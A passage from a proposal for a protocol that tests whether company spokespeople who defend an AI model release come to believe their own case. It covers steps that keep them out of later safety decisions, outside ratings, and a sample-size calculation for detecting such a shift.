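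3. Before each interview, the speaker writes down the two or three strongest reasons why the decision may be wrong. They discuss these with a well-informed person outside the communications team whose opinion they do not know.
4. For the next six months, nobody who has defended the release helps to decide whether another model is safe. The evaluators report directly to the board.
5. After three and six months, the outside body asks both groups for new ratings and forecasts. It publishes only the averages.

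The company would have to give up some control over who speaks for it, and the outside body would need access to confidential material. The company would also be unable to use some good communicators for interviews and some good evaluators for the next safety decision.

The protocol would have failed if, after six months, the speakers had moved further towards the company's position than the volunteers who stayed silent, by more than the margin of error. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed earlier, then with 70 people in each group that margin is

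1.96 × 15 × √(2/70) ≈ 5 points

A gap of 8 points would therefore show that speakers were persuading themselves despite the safeguards, but a gap of 2 points would be inconclusive because the study could easily miss a shift as small as the debaters'. Few companies have 140 suitable volunteers for one release, so several would probably have to run the protocol together or repeat it over multiple releases.
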